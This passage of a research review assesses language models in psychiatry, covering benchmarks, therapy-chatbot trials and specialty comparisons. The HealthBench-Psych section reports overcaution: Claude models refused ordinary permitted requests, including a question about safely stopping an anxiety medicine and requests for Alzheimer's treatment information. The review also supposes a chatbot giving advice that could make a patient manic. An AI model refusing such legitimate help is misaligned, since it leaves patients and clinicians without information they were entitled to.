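F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision (positive predictive value) is 1 because depression is correct, and recall (sensitivity) is 0.5 because the model missed the alcohol use disorder. Dennis's case would therefore have an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5's F1 on this task was only 0.52, so strict marking doesn't fully explain the low score. Some of it may reflect the disagreement among psychiatrists that the DSM-5 field trials found. But no psychiatrists took the test, so the result can't show a gap between them and GPT-5.

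The high scores on other tasks should also be discounted somewhat. The textbooks are probably in the models' training data, and their cases are tidier than real ones. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 15 models tested, also graded the open-ended answers by comparing them with the textbooks' answers. Fouda and colleagues see a role for models in education, documentation and preliminary assessments, but not in unsupervised decisions about crises or starting medicines.

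Patients' questions are closer to everyday use. Dennis might ask whether escitalopram, a common antidepressant, will make him drowsy while driving. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), ten psychiatrists rated the answers that ChatGPT and MIND gave to 38 questions about this drug. MIND is the researchers' own system and draws only on patient-education material.

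| Share of ratings that agreed the answer was | ChatGPT | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| Complete | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Safe | 83.4% | 83.9% |

About one in six of the psychiatrists' safety ratings for ChatGPT's answers were not "safe", but the average scores imply that most of these were "unsure" (about 11% of all ratings) rather than "unsafe" (about 5%). ChatGPT's answers averaged only 45 words, which probably made them less complete.

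The psychiatrists hardly agreed with one another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among raters on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11. The answers date from mid-2025. None were written by clinicians, so this study can't show a gap between models and clinicians either. An automated grader had rated MIND the more accurate of the two, but the psychiatrists judged the opposite. This is a reason for caution about any benchmark that a model grades. The psychiatrists thought that 84.5% of the questions needed a discussion with a doctor.

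Together, these results make it unlikely that a recent model gives bad advice because it lacks knowledge of psychiatry. They do not show that a model can conduct a consultation because, as Armitage points out, real patients do not present information as succinctly as examination questions do. Researchers have also scored live chatbot therapy on a scale designed for human therapists. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* that the chatbots showed remarkable empathy but did not consistently adapt their techniques to the individual.

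### Disclosure and access

Dennis could lose his job if his employer learned how much he drinks. He may understate his drinking to a psychiatrist, who will take notes, but tell a language model the true amount. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, and more willing to disclose things or express sadness, than people who believed a human was operating it.

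People have confided in computers since the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. *Conversational AI in Pediatric Mental Health* notes that people disclosed personal information to it. ELIZA picked out keywords and turned them into questions without understanding what people typed, so people's openness with a chatbot is poor evidence that its replies are good. What Dennis discloses will help him only if the model identifies it as important and follows it up. Privacy also won't lead him to mention a symptom that he doesn't recognise as one.

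Limited access to care is a stronger argument for using language models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures that more than a billion people have a mental health condition and that there is a median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety get any care. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that even in high-income countries, only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment.

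Shortages vary by place and service. Kuta and colleagues put average waits for mental health care at more than three months, but in England the median NHS Talking Therapies service starts treatment 21 days after referral. SmarterArticles argues that the serious gaps in England are in children's services and in care for severe, lasting illness, where a chatbot is a less obvious substitute.

Kuta and colleagues also cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level problems do not seek professional help. Some see no need for it, some want to cope alone, and others feel too busy. Training more psychiatrists would do little for them, but a chatbot already on their phones might help. In the surveys covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, between 24% and 48.7% of language-model users turn to one for mental health.

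### Do users get better?

The best-known test of whether such users benefit is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Its developers trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change the habits that go with them. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the trial as the first of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues report the results in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Kuta and colleagues later compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT. Huang, Wu and colleagues compared a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 with undergraduates they had trained as counsellors (*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, 2026).

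| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result | Length | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder | Waiting list | Greater improvement with Therabot in all three conditions | 4 weeks, then 4 more of optional use | Staff stepped in 15 times over safety and corrected 13 replies |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT, or no intervention | Lower depression than with no intervention: d = 0.47 for ChatMind, 0.44 for ChatGPT | 3 weeks | Automated crisis detection in ChatMind; ChatGPT's built-in safeguards |
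| Huang and colleagues | 90 adults aged 18 to 30 with mild to severe anxiety | Student counsellors, or no intervention | No significant advantage over no intervention for either | 4 weeks | Researchers monitored every chatbot conversation |

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups relative to how widely individual scores vary:

d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation

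Kuta and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. If the standard deviation were 5 points, a d of 0.47 would mean a difference of about 2.4 points. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatMind user would do better than a randomly chosen control participant about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

SmarterArticles reports that symptoms in the Therabot trial fell by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns. These figures cover only Therabot's users and do not subtract any improvement on the waiting list. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would improve anyway. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of another chatbot without a control group. Depression fell by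 a d of 0.93 within ten weeks, about twice the effect in Kuta and colleagues' trial, but this d compares users with their own earlier scores and so includes any natural recovery. Even so, the researchers placed 57.2% of the users in a group they classed as not responding.

Time and attention may have made the difference for people who did benefit. Therabot's users spent an average of just over six hours with it. Hish and colleagues note that American community psychiatrists may have only 15 to 20 minutes for a follow-up visit, so six hours is equivalent to about 20 visits. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatMind had a structured method for guiding users towards solutions, yet it did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. By contrast, *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025) reports a pilot trial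 with 60 Afghan women in which GPT-4 reduced anxiety and depression more when its instructions called for empathetic, trauma-sensitive replies than when it had no special instructions. Both trials were too small to settle whether a chatbot's approach matters.

People may expect more from a human, which can also affect the results. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by telling both treatment groups that their therapist was an AI. The people who actually had the chatbot still reported less benefit, so the conversations themselves probably differed. But the chatbot used GPT-3.5, an old model, and a current one might do better. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that participants in a Swedish trial of support for social anxiety expected more from a human therapist but improved almost as much when the feedback came from AI.

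Schoshani and colleagues' *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), a 12-week trial in distressed university students, provides the most favourable comparison with human treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used the AI platform were less anxious at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger bond with the AI improved more, though feeling better may also have strengthened the bond. The investigators think the AI is best suited to early intervention or to supplementing other care, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*.

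A longer trial was less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that new and expectant mothers with access to a generative chatbot had no less anxiety or depression over a year. Offering access is a weaker intervention than prompting people every day, as the Therabot team did for the first four weeks, but it is closer to what happens when a company releases an app.

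Pooled trials show modest average benefits from chatbots. Sohn, Ha and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, combined 39 randomised trials of chatbots, including older ones that follow fixed rules. SmarterArticles gives the average effect sizes as 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, and notes that 35 of the trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. An effect size of 0.31 means that a chatbot user would do better than someone in the control group about 59% of the time. A meta-analysis limited to generative chatbots also found a modest average benefit, but *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* notes that its prediction intervals were wide, so the next trial could have quite a different result.

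None of this shows that a chatbot gives safe advice to everyone who opens it. Of the 210 people in the Therabot trial, 106 were given the chatbot, and staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns. At that rate, a million users would need about 140,000 interventions. Researchers also choose who takes part. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental illness, a history of substance abuse, or a major depressive episode or suicide attempt in the previous month, so Dennis could not have joined.

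Mood scores are also a poor measure of the quality of advice. Talking to a chatbot every evening might make Dennis feel better and lower his PHQ-9 score, even while he follows its suggestion to ask for an antidepressant that could make him manic.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that only 16% of interventions using language-model chatbots have had rigorous clinical efficacy testing. The figure comes from a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Yining Hua and colleagues, who examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. According to SmarterArticles, the reviewers sorted the studies into three stages: bench tests of whether the system works technically, pilot studies of whether people will use it, and efficacy tests of whether symptoms improve.

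*Cloze* (2026), a paper on a platform for research into chatbot conversations, also explains that the 16% is the share of language-model studies that reached the efficacy stage. Of the language-model studies, 77% were still in early validation. Across all 160 studies, including those of older rule-based chatbots, 47% had tested efficacy.

The reviewers therefore counted published studies, not products, so one chatbot can appear several times and most apps don't appear at all. A trial that found no benefit would still count towards the 16%. The review ended in 2024, before Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot results and the other individual trials described above appeared, so its figure for the research is out of date. SmarterArticles argues that the share of products with such testing is almost certainly lower, because tested products are the ones that reach academic journals. That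 is plausible for specialised apps, but many people use ChatGPT, which Kuta and colleagues tested in versions that OpenAI has since replaced.

BN and colleagues also cite a review of 132 studies. Among the studies in which clients used the system, 16% screened its output for harmful content and 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risk such as self-harm. These figures may matter more than the better-known 16% figure to someone deciding whether to release a chatbot to the public.

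### The comparison with no care

For a person who would otherwise see nobody, a waiting list is close to the real alternative to a chatbot, and a small benefit over it may be worth having. It is an imperfect stand-in for having no care, since people who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere. Researchers often criticise waiting lists as a weak comparison because almost any friendly attention might do better, which is a fair objection if the question is whether a chatbot's therapeutic method works. Any benefit from a chatbot may also fade. BN and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months after treatment.

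Some people who use chatbots have other care available. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* concerns patients who were already seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. A chatbot could help these patients between appointments, and Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that mental health apps can make ordinary therapy more effective when patients use them this way. But a chatbot could also replace an appointment. Dennis has already seen a psychiatrist, so a chatbot that was merely better than nothing would leave him worse off if he used it instead of going back.

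A chatbot helps people who have no access to a clinician only if they do better with it than they would on their own. In the Oxford trial of medical scenarios, using a language model gave participants no such advantage. Someone without a psychiatrist may still have a sister who notices that he has stopped sleeping and takes him to a hospital. A chatbot that persuades him he only needs rest would leave him worse off.

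## Scores in psychiatry compared with other specialties

Researchers have scored the same language models in psychiatry and in other fields to look for a specialty gap, meaning that the models tend to give worse advice in psychiatry. The results depend on the task. Models usually do about as well in psychiatry as elsewhere on examination questions, written cases and the health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. They do much worse in psychiatry on real consultations from a Chinese internet hospital, and when they have to list what a psychiatrist would want to know about a patient.

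### Examination questions and written cases

*Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* uses 1,426 multiple-choice case questions to compare the models with people who answered the same questions on Medscape, a website for clinicians.

| Specialty | Questions | Medscape respondents | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 766 | 83.3% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
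| Minor specialties | 390 | 85.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Paediatrics | 108 | 92.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Major surgery | 87 | 87.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| Psychiatry | 75 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 97.3% |

Psychiatry was GPT-4o's lowest-scoring specialty group and o1's highest, but o1 answered only ten more psychiatry questions correctly than GPT-4o. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's psychiatry score (75.7% to 92.3%) includes its scores in every other group, so its lower score in psychiatry may be due to chance. o1 also scored higher than the Medscape respondents in psychiatry, so these results don't show it trailing clinicians there.

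*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* used a different set of questions, and psychiatry was one of GPT-4o's stronger fields. GPT-4o scored 84.4% in psychiatry and 70.9% in both internal medicine and surgery. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.4% in psychiatry, 73.5% in internal medicine and 70.5% in surgery. GPT-4o's knowledge of psychiatry did not change between the two studies, so much of the difference must come from the questions, since easy questions in a specialty raise every model's score.

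Results from two other sets of examination questions also differ on how well models do in psychiatry. *PeruMedQA* (2025) uses 8,380 questions from Peruvian specialty examinations, and Google's MedGemma 27B answered 89.3% of the psychiatric ones correctly. Surgical fields had the largest share of questions that every model got wrong. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, which uses questions from the American medical licensing examination, OpenAI's models scored only 60% to 70% in psychiatry, well behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's. But there were only 15 psychiatric questions, and a model that gets 10 of them right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 85%.

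Results on written cases are similar. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) had two doctors score five models' diagnoses and reasoning on 180 cases from 16 specialties. The maximum score was 18. In English, o3's median was 17 in psychiatry and 18 overall, GPT-4-Turbo's was 16 and 17, and DeepSeek-R1's was 16 for both. Psychiatry had only eight cases, and the doctors, both general practitioners, often disagreed on scores, so a one-point difference is too small to count as a specialty gap.

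According to *Calling Doctor GPT*, Penn State researchers collected 212 questions about real and imaginary health problems from 34 people, along with a chatbot's answers, and nine physicians rated the answers. The paper on the project, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), reports that psychiatry was among the lowest-rated specialties for quality of information and for understanding and reasoning, with a median of 3 on each. The lowest ratings for validity were in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. Participants chose which of four models to use, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, so a specialty could also score badly because more people picked a weak model for it.

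*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which models had to gather the facts themselves. The model starts with a one-sentence referral. It then questions a program that plays the patient, and it requests examinations and tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Accuracy was 51.3% in psychiatry, among the highest of any specialty, compared with 26.9% in lung medicine.

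This result offers limited reassurance. There were only 18 psychiatric cases, and the simulated patient answers truthfully from a script, so the test leaves out patients who falsely deny hearing voices or insist they are just tired. The journal's cases also end in a firm diagnosis, often confirmed by a tissue sample or other definitive test. Psychiatric cases that meet this standard may well have a physical cause, which would make them unrepresentative of cases like Dennis's.

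Some comparisons between specialties leave out psychiatry. *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 specialties, including toxicology and vascular surgery, but has no psychiatric cases. A claim that a model does well "across medicine" may therefore be based on no psychiatric cases at all.

### Real consultations at an internet hospital

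The clearest sign of a gap between specialties comes from the MedRealMM test. Zhou and colleagues built it from 5,620 consultations across 64 departments on JD Health, a Chinese platform where patients and doctors exchange messages and images. They cut off each consultation just before a reply that called for clinical judgement and had 19 models write that reply. They scored the models' replies and the doctor's original reply in the same way.

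In psychiatry, neither the models nor the hospital's doctors scored above 40. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models, usually scored 51 to 58, so its psychiatry score was at least 11 points lower than usual.

The doctors also scored low in psychiatry, which suggests that the cases, the format or the rubrics made high marks hard for anyone to get. These doctors treat such patients for a living, and their replies averaged 50 in a sample of 200 cases from the benchmark. If the models alone had scored lower in psychiatry, poor psychiatric skill would be the natural explanation.

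Zhou and colleagues included a consultation only if the patient had uploaded an image that mattered for the next reply, such as a photograph of a rash, a laboratory report or a prescription. That suits dermatology, but most psychiatric consultations depend on what the patient says. Dennis would be eligible only if he had sent, for example, a photograph of his pill packet and the reply depended on it. The psychiatric cases are therefore unusual, and probably include more questions about medicines and test results than a psychiatrist normally gets. The researchers also removed cases that depended on an image they could not anonymise, such as a full photograph of the face.

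Length may also matter, because JD Health limits how much a doctor can write in one message and MedRealMM's rubrics include similar limits. A dermatologist may be able to name a rash and a cream in two sentences, but a reply to Dennis might need to ask about suicidal thoughts and past periods of high energy, explain why an antidepressant could be risky, and suggest an appointment. A doctor would normally spread this over several messages, but MedRealMM scores only one.

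Claude Opus 4.7 drafted each rubric from the case and the doctor's original reply, and physicians then requested changes over three rounds. This procedure could favour Claude's idea of a good answer or the approach of the doctor who replied. Neither bias readily explains the lower scores in psychiatry, since Claude and the doctors both scored badly there. A more likely explanation is that the rubrics reward one defensible plan where psychiatrists would accept several.

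The doctors were also working fast. The platform expects a reply within about 20 seconds. For the sample of 200 cases, Zhou and colleagues collected a second set of physicians' replies, this time with ample time and access to reference materials:

| Who wrote the reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ample time | 60.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Doctors at routine speed | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9 |
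| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 |

Claude has no clinician gap when compared with doctors working at routine speed, but it has a gap of more than 9 points when compared with physicians who had time to think. Zhou and colleagues do not report the second comparison for psychiatry, where it would be most useful. If psychiatrists with time to think scored 60 on the psychiatric cases, the models would have a large clinician gap that the doctors' hurried replies had hidden. If they also scored 40, the problem would more likely be the rubrics or the format.

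The stage of the consultation may also explain the difference in scores. When the next step was to take a history, the doctors scored about 70 and every model scored below 50. When the reply had to combine a diagnosis with an explanation and recommend treatment, most models scored below 40. A department with many consultations at that later stage would get low scores whatever its specialty, and the published results do not separate the effect of specialty from the effect of stage.

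How good a score of 40 is depends on the benchmark. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to score 38 models on 2,756 text-only cases from online medical communities, and the best model averaged 39.2% across all specialties. Psychiatry stands out in MedRealMM because models scored higher in the other departments under the same rules. It is unclear how many psychiatric cases produced that result, and Zhou and colleagues warn that some of the smaller subspecialties have few cases.

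### What a specialist would want to know

A family doctor who is unsure how to treat Dennis could write to a psychiatrist for advice without arranging an appointment. Stanford Health Care runs a service like this, and its specialists have written a template for each common problem that lists what the family doctor must or should include. A template for depression might list earlier periods of high energy, medicines already tried, drinking and suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrist replies in writing and can't easily ask for more, so missing information can lead to worse advice.

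McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested whether models could write these templates. The researchers started with 145 from 20 specialties and used 20 to find a good prompt for each model. For the other 125, the model received only the specialty and the name of the condition. OpenAI's o3 then checked whether each item on the specialists' template had an equivalent on the model's. Coverage is the share that did:

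coverage = specialists' items that also appear in the model's template / all the specialists' items

If the psychiatrist's template for depression had eight items and a model's template included five of them, coverage would be 62.5%, however many other items the model added. Long templates therefore have an advantage:

| Model | Coverage, all specialties | Length relative to the specialists' templates |
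|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.2% | 2.58 times |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.0% | 2.07 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 1.56 times |
| Kimi K2 | 78.2% | 1.50 times |
| GPT-4o | 76.0% | 1.47 times |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.2% | 1.27 times |

Coverage was 97.4% in nephrology (kidney medicine), 95.4% in endocrinology and 93.1% in cardiology, but only 61.5% in psychiatry. Pain medicine (68.2%) and sleep medicine (73.1%) were also low, and LGBTQ+ medicine (61.4%) was slightly lower than psychiatry. The researchers then had a model rank the items by importance and cut each template to the length of the specialists' own. The strongest specialties kept about 70% coverage, while psychiatry and pain medicine fell below 45%. Coverage in psychiatry fell to 36% for o3, the best model at full length.

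McCoy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of information each field uses. A nephrologist relies on laboratory results, which are easy to list. A psychiatrist needs context about the patient's life, which is harder for models to generate and tends to be omitted first when space is short. This explanation is plausible, and such omissions matter for patients as well as colleagues, because a model that does not list past periods of high energy as important may leave them out of its questions to Dennis.

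Another plausible explanation is that psychiatrists agree less with one another about what to ask. Two nephrologists would probably write similar lists, since the same few tests settle most of their questions, while two psychiatrists might ask for different parts of the history. If a second psychiatrist matched only 60% or 70% of the first one's items, the model would be doing as well as a human. Nobody tested this. The 125 templates covered 20 specialties, or about six each, so the psychiatric figure may reflect the preferences of very few people.

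The study shows how much a specialist's list depends on the circumstances. Doctors in other fields reviewed 20 new templates by o3. They judged 96.2% of the items clinically appropriate and an average of 18 per template necessary. Stanford's own templates, which specialists had written with busy family doctors in mind, averaged 8 items. McCoy and colleagues accept that an item missing from the original may be reasonable, or even an improvement, and that there is no universal gold standard for a template.

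### Mental health conversations in HealthBench

HealthBench does not label its 5,000 conversations by specialty, so a good overall score can hide a poor one in psychiatry. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the psychiatric conversations from the rest. A language model screened all 5,000, and three licensed clinicians reviewed its selection without seeing its labels. The researchers mixed in 150 conversations that the model had rejected, to see how many it had missed. The clinicians judged that nine of these were psychiatric, so the team searched the rejected conversations again. The final set has 610 conversations, each of which at least two clinicians considered to be mainly about mental health.

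The researchers tested 20 models and had three of them, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade all the replies. Only a few of the 20 have a published score on the whole of HealthBench, and those scores come from one grader, GPT-4.1. With the same grader, the results are close:

| Model | Psychiatric conversations | All of HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.499 | 0.52 |
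| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.125 | 0.16 |

The whole benchmark includes the psychiatric conversations, but leaving them out would change its scores by less than 0.01. GPT-4.1 scores the same in psychiatry as on the whole benchmark. The other two models score 0.02 to 0.04 lower in psychiatry, which is a small difference compared with the 36-point gap between nephrology and psychiatry in the template study.

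Scores should be compared only when they come from the same grader. GPT-4.1 averages 0.512 on the psychiatric conversations across all three graders, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gives much higher scores than the other two. Comparing that average with the published 0.48 would make GPT-4.1 look better at psychiatry than at the rest of medicine.

On the three-grader average, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the top score of 0.627. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were so close behind that the order of these five may be chance. More surprisingly, the newest release at the time scored below its predecessor in three model families:

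| Family | Predecessor | Newest release tested | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | K2.6: 0.627 | K3: 0.568 | −0.059 (−0.077 to −0.041) |
| Claude | Opus 5: 0.620 | Fable 5: 0.591 | −0.029 (−0.045 to −0.013) |
| GPT | 5.5: 0.624 | 5.6 Sol: 0.610 | −0.014 (−0.026 to −0.002) |

The falls in score are clear for Kimi and Claude but marginal for GPT. Flathers and colleagues point out that all three families had improved on general benchmarks, so better models do not automatically give better replies about mental health. But the researchers did not run the newer models on the rest of HealthBench, so the falls are not evidence that models do worse in psychiatry than in other specialties. The newer models may have lost points on every kind of health conversation, perhaps because their style of reply changed.

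Two models gave no reply to some of the 610 conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 and Claude Fable 5 refused three. Opus 5's refusals were mostly about psychiatric medicines or came from clinicians asking for help with patient care. In one, a user wanted to stop an anxiety medicine whose name they could not remember, and asked whether it was safe to throw the pills away that day. Some anxiety medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, so not answering could do harm. All three of Fable 5's refusals concerned Alzheimer's disease, including a request for information on the latest treatments. Leaving out the refused conversations would raise Opus 5's score from 0.620 to 0.631, slightly above Kimi K2.6.

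HealthBench-Psych is also a poor measure of how models handle emergencies. The largest category is mental health around pregnancy and birth, with 112 conversations, followed by anxiety with 84. Only 19 are about suicidality or self-harm. A model that scored 0.62 on everything else and zero on those 19 would still average 0.60, a drop small enough to be mistaken for chance variation. The conversations are also synthetic, and the study has no clinicians' replies to the psychiatric set, so it cannot measure the gap between models and clinicians.

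### How the reference standard can create a gap

A model can score lower in psychiatry than in cardiology even if it is equally good at both, because the reference standard may be wrong more often in psychiatry. Take a test with a yes-or-no diagnosis. Let *p* be how often the model is right and *r* how often the reference standard is right. If their errors are independent, the model scores a point when both are right or both are wrong:

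score = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients and the reference standard is right for 80. If their errors are independent, both will be right for 72 patients and both wrong for 2, so the model scores 74%. In a specialty whose reference standard is right 95% of the time, the same model scores 86%. The scores differ by 12 points even though the model is equally accurate in both specialties. Even a perfect model would score only 80% against the weaker standard.

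A clinician gap shrinks in the same conditions. Imagine that a doctor who is right 95% of the time takes both tests:

| Reference standard is right | Model (right 90% of the time) | Doctor (right 95% of the time) | Measured clinician gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 86% | 90.5% | 4.5 points |
| 80% of the time | 74% | 77% | 3 points |

The true difference is 5 points in both rows. An unreliable reference standard can therefore make psychiatry look harder for models than it is, and make models look closer to a good psychiatrist than they are.

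The figures of 80% and 95% are realistic. If two clinicians are each right 80% of the time about a condition that half their patients have, and their errors are independent, their kappa will be 0.36. At 95%, it will be 0.81. The DSM-5 field trials found kappas of 0.28 for major depression and 0.78 for dementia, so one psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression could easily be as unreliable as the 80% standard.

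However, errors are often not independent. A model and a psychiatrist might both miss bipolar disorder in Dennis because he never mentioned his good fortnight, and the model's wrong answer would then be scored as correct. If the model is right 90% of the time and the standard is right 80% of the time, the score could range from 70%, if they never err on the same patient, to 90%, if the standard shares all of the model's errors.

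Test designers can reduce the problem by using more than one expert. If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time, again with independent errors, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. The model in the example would then score 82% instead of 74%. A panel helps less when all its members rely on the same incomplete history.

This could explain part of the conflict between the studies. Examiners usually write each case to fit its answer, so the answer key is seldom wrong, and models do well on psychiatric questions. Psychiatry scores were low in the template study, which relied on lists from a small number of specialists, and in MedRealMM, where each rubric started from one doctor's reply. But the formula applies to yes-or-no diagnoses, which neither study used, so it can't show how much of either gap came from the reference standard.

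### Specialty gap or clinician gap?

The evidence does not support the claim that models generally do worse in psychiatry than in other specialties. A model that answers Dennis's question about his knee well will probably do about as well with a factual question about depression. Models did do worse in psychiatry on two narrower tasks, writing a short reply to a real patient and anticipating what a specialist needs to know. Both tasks are closer to a consultation than an exam question is, so they deserve more weight than the number of studies on each side would suggest. Still, it is unclear whether the models were at fault, because doctors scored equally low in MedRealMM and the template study had no second psychiatrist.

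The evidence for a clinician gap is even weaker, mainly because so few researchers have looked for one. Only the Medscape comparison and MedRealMM report human scores for psychiatry. In the Medscape comparison, o1 outscored the people who had answered the same questions. In MedRealMM, the doctors and the models all scored 40 or below, and the doctors had only seconds to reply.

A better test would give the same psychiatric cases to the models and to psychiatrists with enough time, and score both against the answers of a panel of other psychiatrists. Adding cardiology cases, with cardiologists both answering and serving on the panel, would also measure the difference between the specialties. If the psychiatrists matched their panel no better than the models did, while the cardiologists matched theirs closely, the low scores in psychiatry would reflect disagreement among psychiatrists. If the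 psychiatrists did much better than the models, Dennis would have good reason to prefer a psychiatrist's advice.

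## Interviewing patients and assessing their mental state

When a psychiatrist sees Dennis, the bus driver, much of the work is getting him to mention things he would otherwise leave out, and judging how he looks and sounds. Exam questions and written cases don't require this work. The best models are about as accurate as junior clinicians at assessing an interview a psychiatrist has already conducted. They do much worse than clinicians when they have to ask the questions themselves, though training can make them better interviewers.

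### Reading a finished interview

Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, filmed psychiatrists conducting three interviews of 24 to 33 minutes. The same standardised patient played a person with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia, without a script, after about an hour's briefing on each. The raters then filled in a form from the AMDP system, which psychiatrists in German-speaking countries widely use to describe a patient's mental state. The form lists 100 symptoms, and the rater marks each as present, absent or not assessable.

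The researchers showed the videos to 108 clinicians from three German hospitals. Most were doctors still training in psychiatry, and half had worked in the field for three years or less. They had to finish the form within 15 minutes of the end of the video. The researchers gave ten language models transcripts of the same interviews, with no description of how the patient looked or behaved. For the reference standard, three senior psychiatrists who had contributed to the AMDP manual rated each video separately and then discussed it until they agreed on every item, which took about three hours per video.

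| Interview | Clinicians' average (range) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% (36–89%) | 81% | 87% |
| Mania | 68% (37–83%) | 76% | 72% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% (36–79%) | 60% | 58% |
| All three | 68% (36–89%) | 72% | 72% |

The researchers picked these two models as the best of the ten after seeing the results, which makes them look somewhat better than they are. All ten models averaged 61% under the same conditions, below the clinicians. None of GPT-5.1's leads over the average clinician was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most of the clinicians were also junior. The idw press release *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* acknowledges that too few experienced specialists took part for a reliable comparison with them. Only three board-certified clinicians rated the schizophrenia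 video.

Pooling the clinicians' answers reverses the result. If each item gets the rating that clinicians chose most often, they are wrong on 69 of the 300 items and right on 77%. GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84, even though its ratings were already a majority vote across three attempts. The two sets of errors were of different kinds:

| Error | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rated an item that the experts considered unassessable | 33 | 44 |
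| Answered "not assessable" when the experts could rate the item | 37 | 5 |
| Marked an absent symptom as present | 9 | 14 |
| Marked a present symptom as absent | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 84 | 69 |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to infer too much from incomplete information, while GPT-5.1 more often declines to answer. The second conclusion is clearer than the first. GPT-5.1 withheld a rating far more often than the clinicians did, but it also guessed at 33 items that nobody could have judged from the interview.

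It was sensible for GPT-5.1 to withhold some ratings, because it had no video and nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness, odd mannerisms and blunted affect, have to be judged by watching the patient. Across the three interviews, it answered "not assessable" for 17 of the 27 ratings of these symptoms. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right. Excluding these symptoms raises its accuracy from 60% to 66% for schizophrenia, from 76% to 81% for mania and from 81% to 85% for depression. The lack of video doesn't explain all the withheld ratings, though, because GPT-5.1 also withheld ratings more often than the clinicians on the other 91 symptoms (19% of the time, against 11%).

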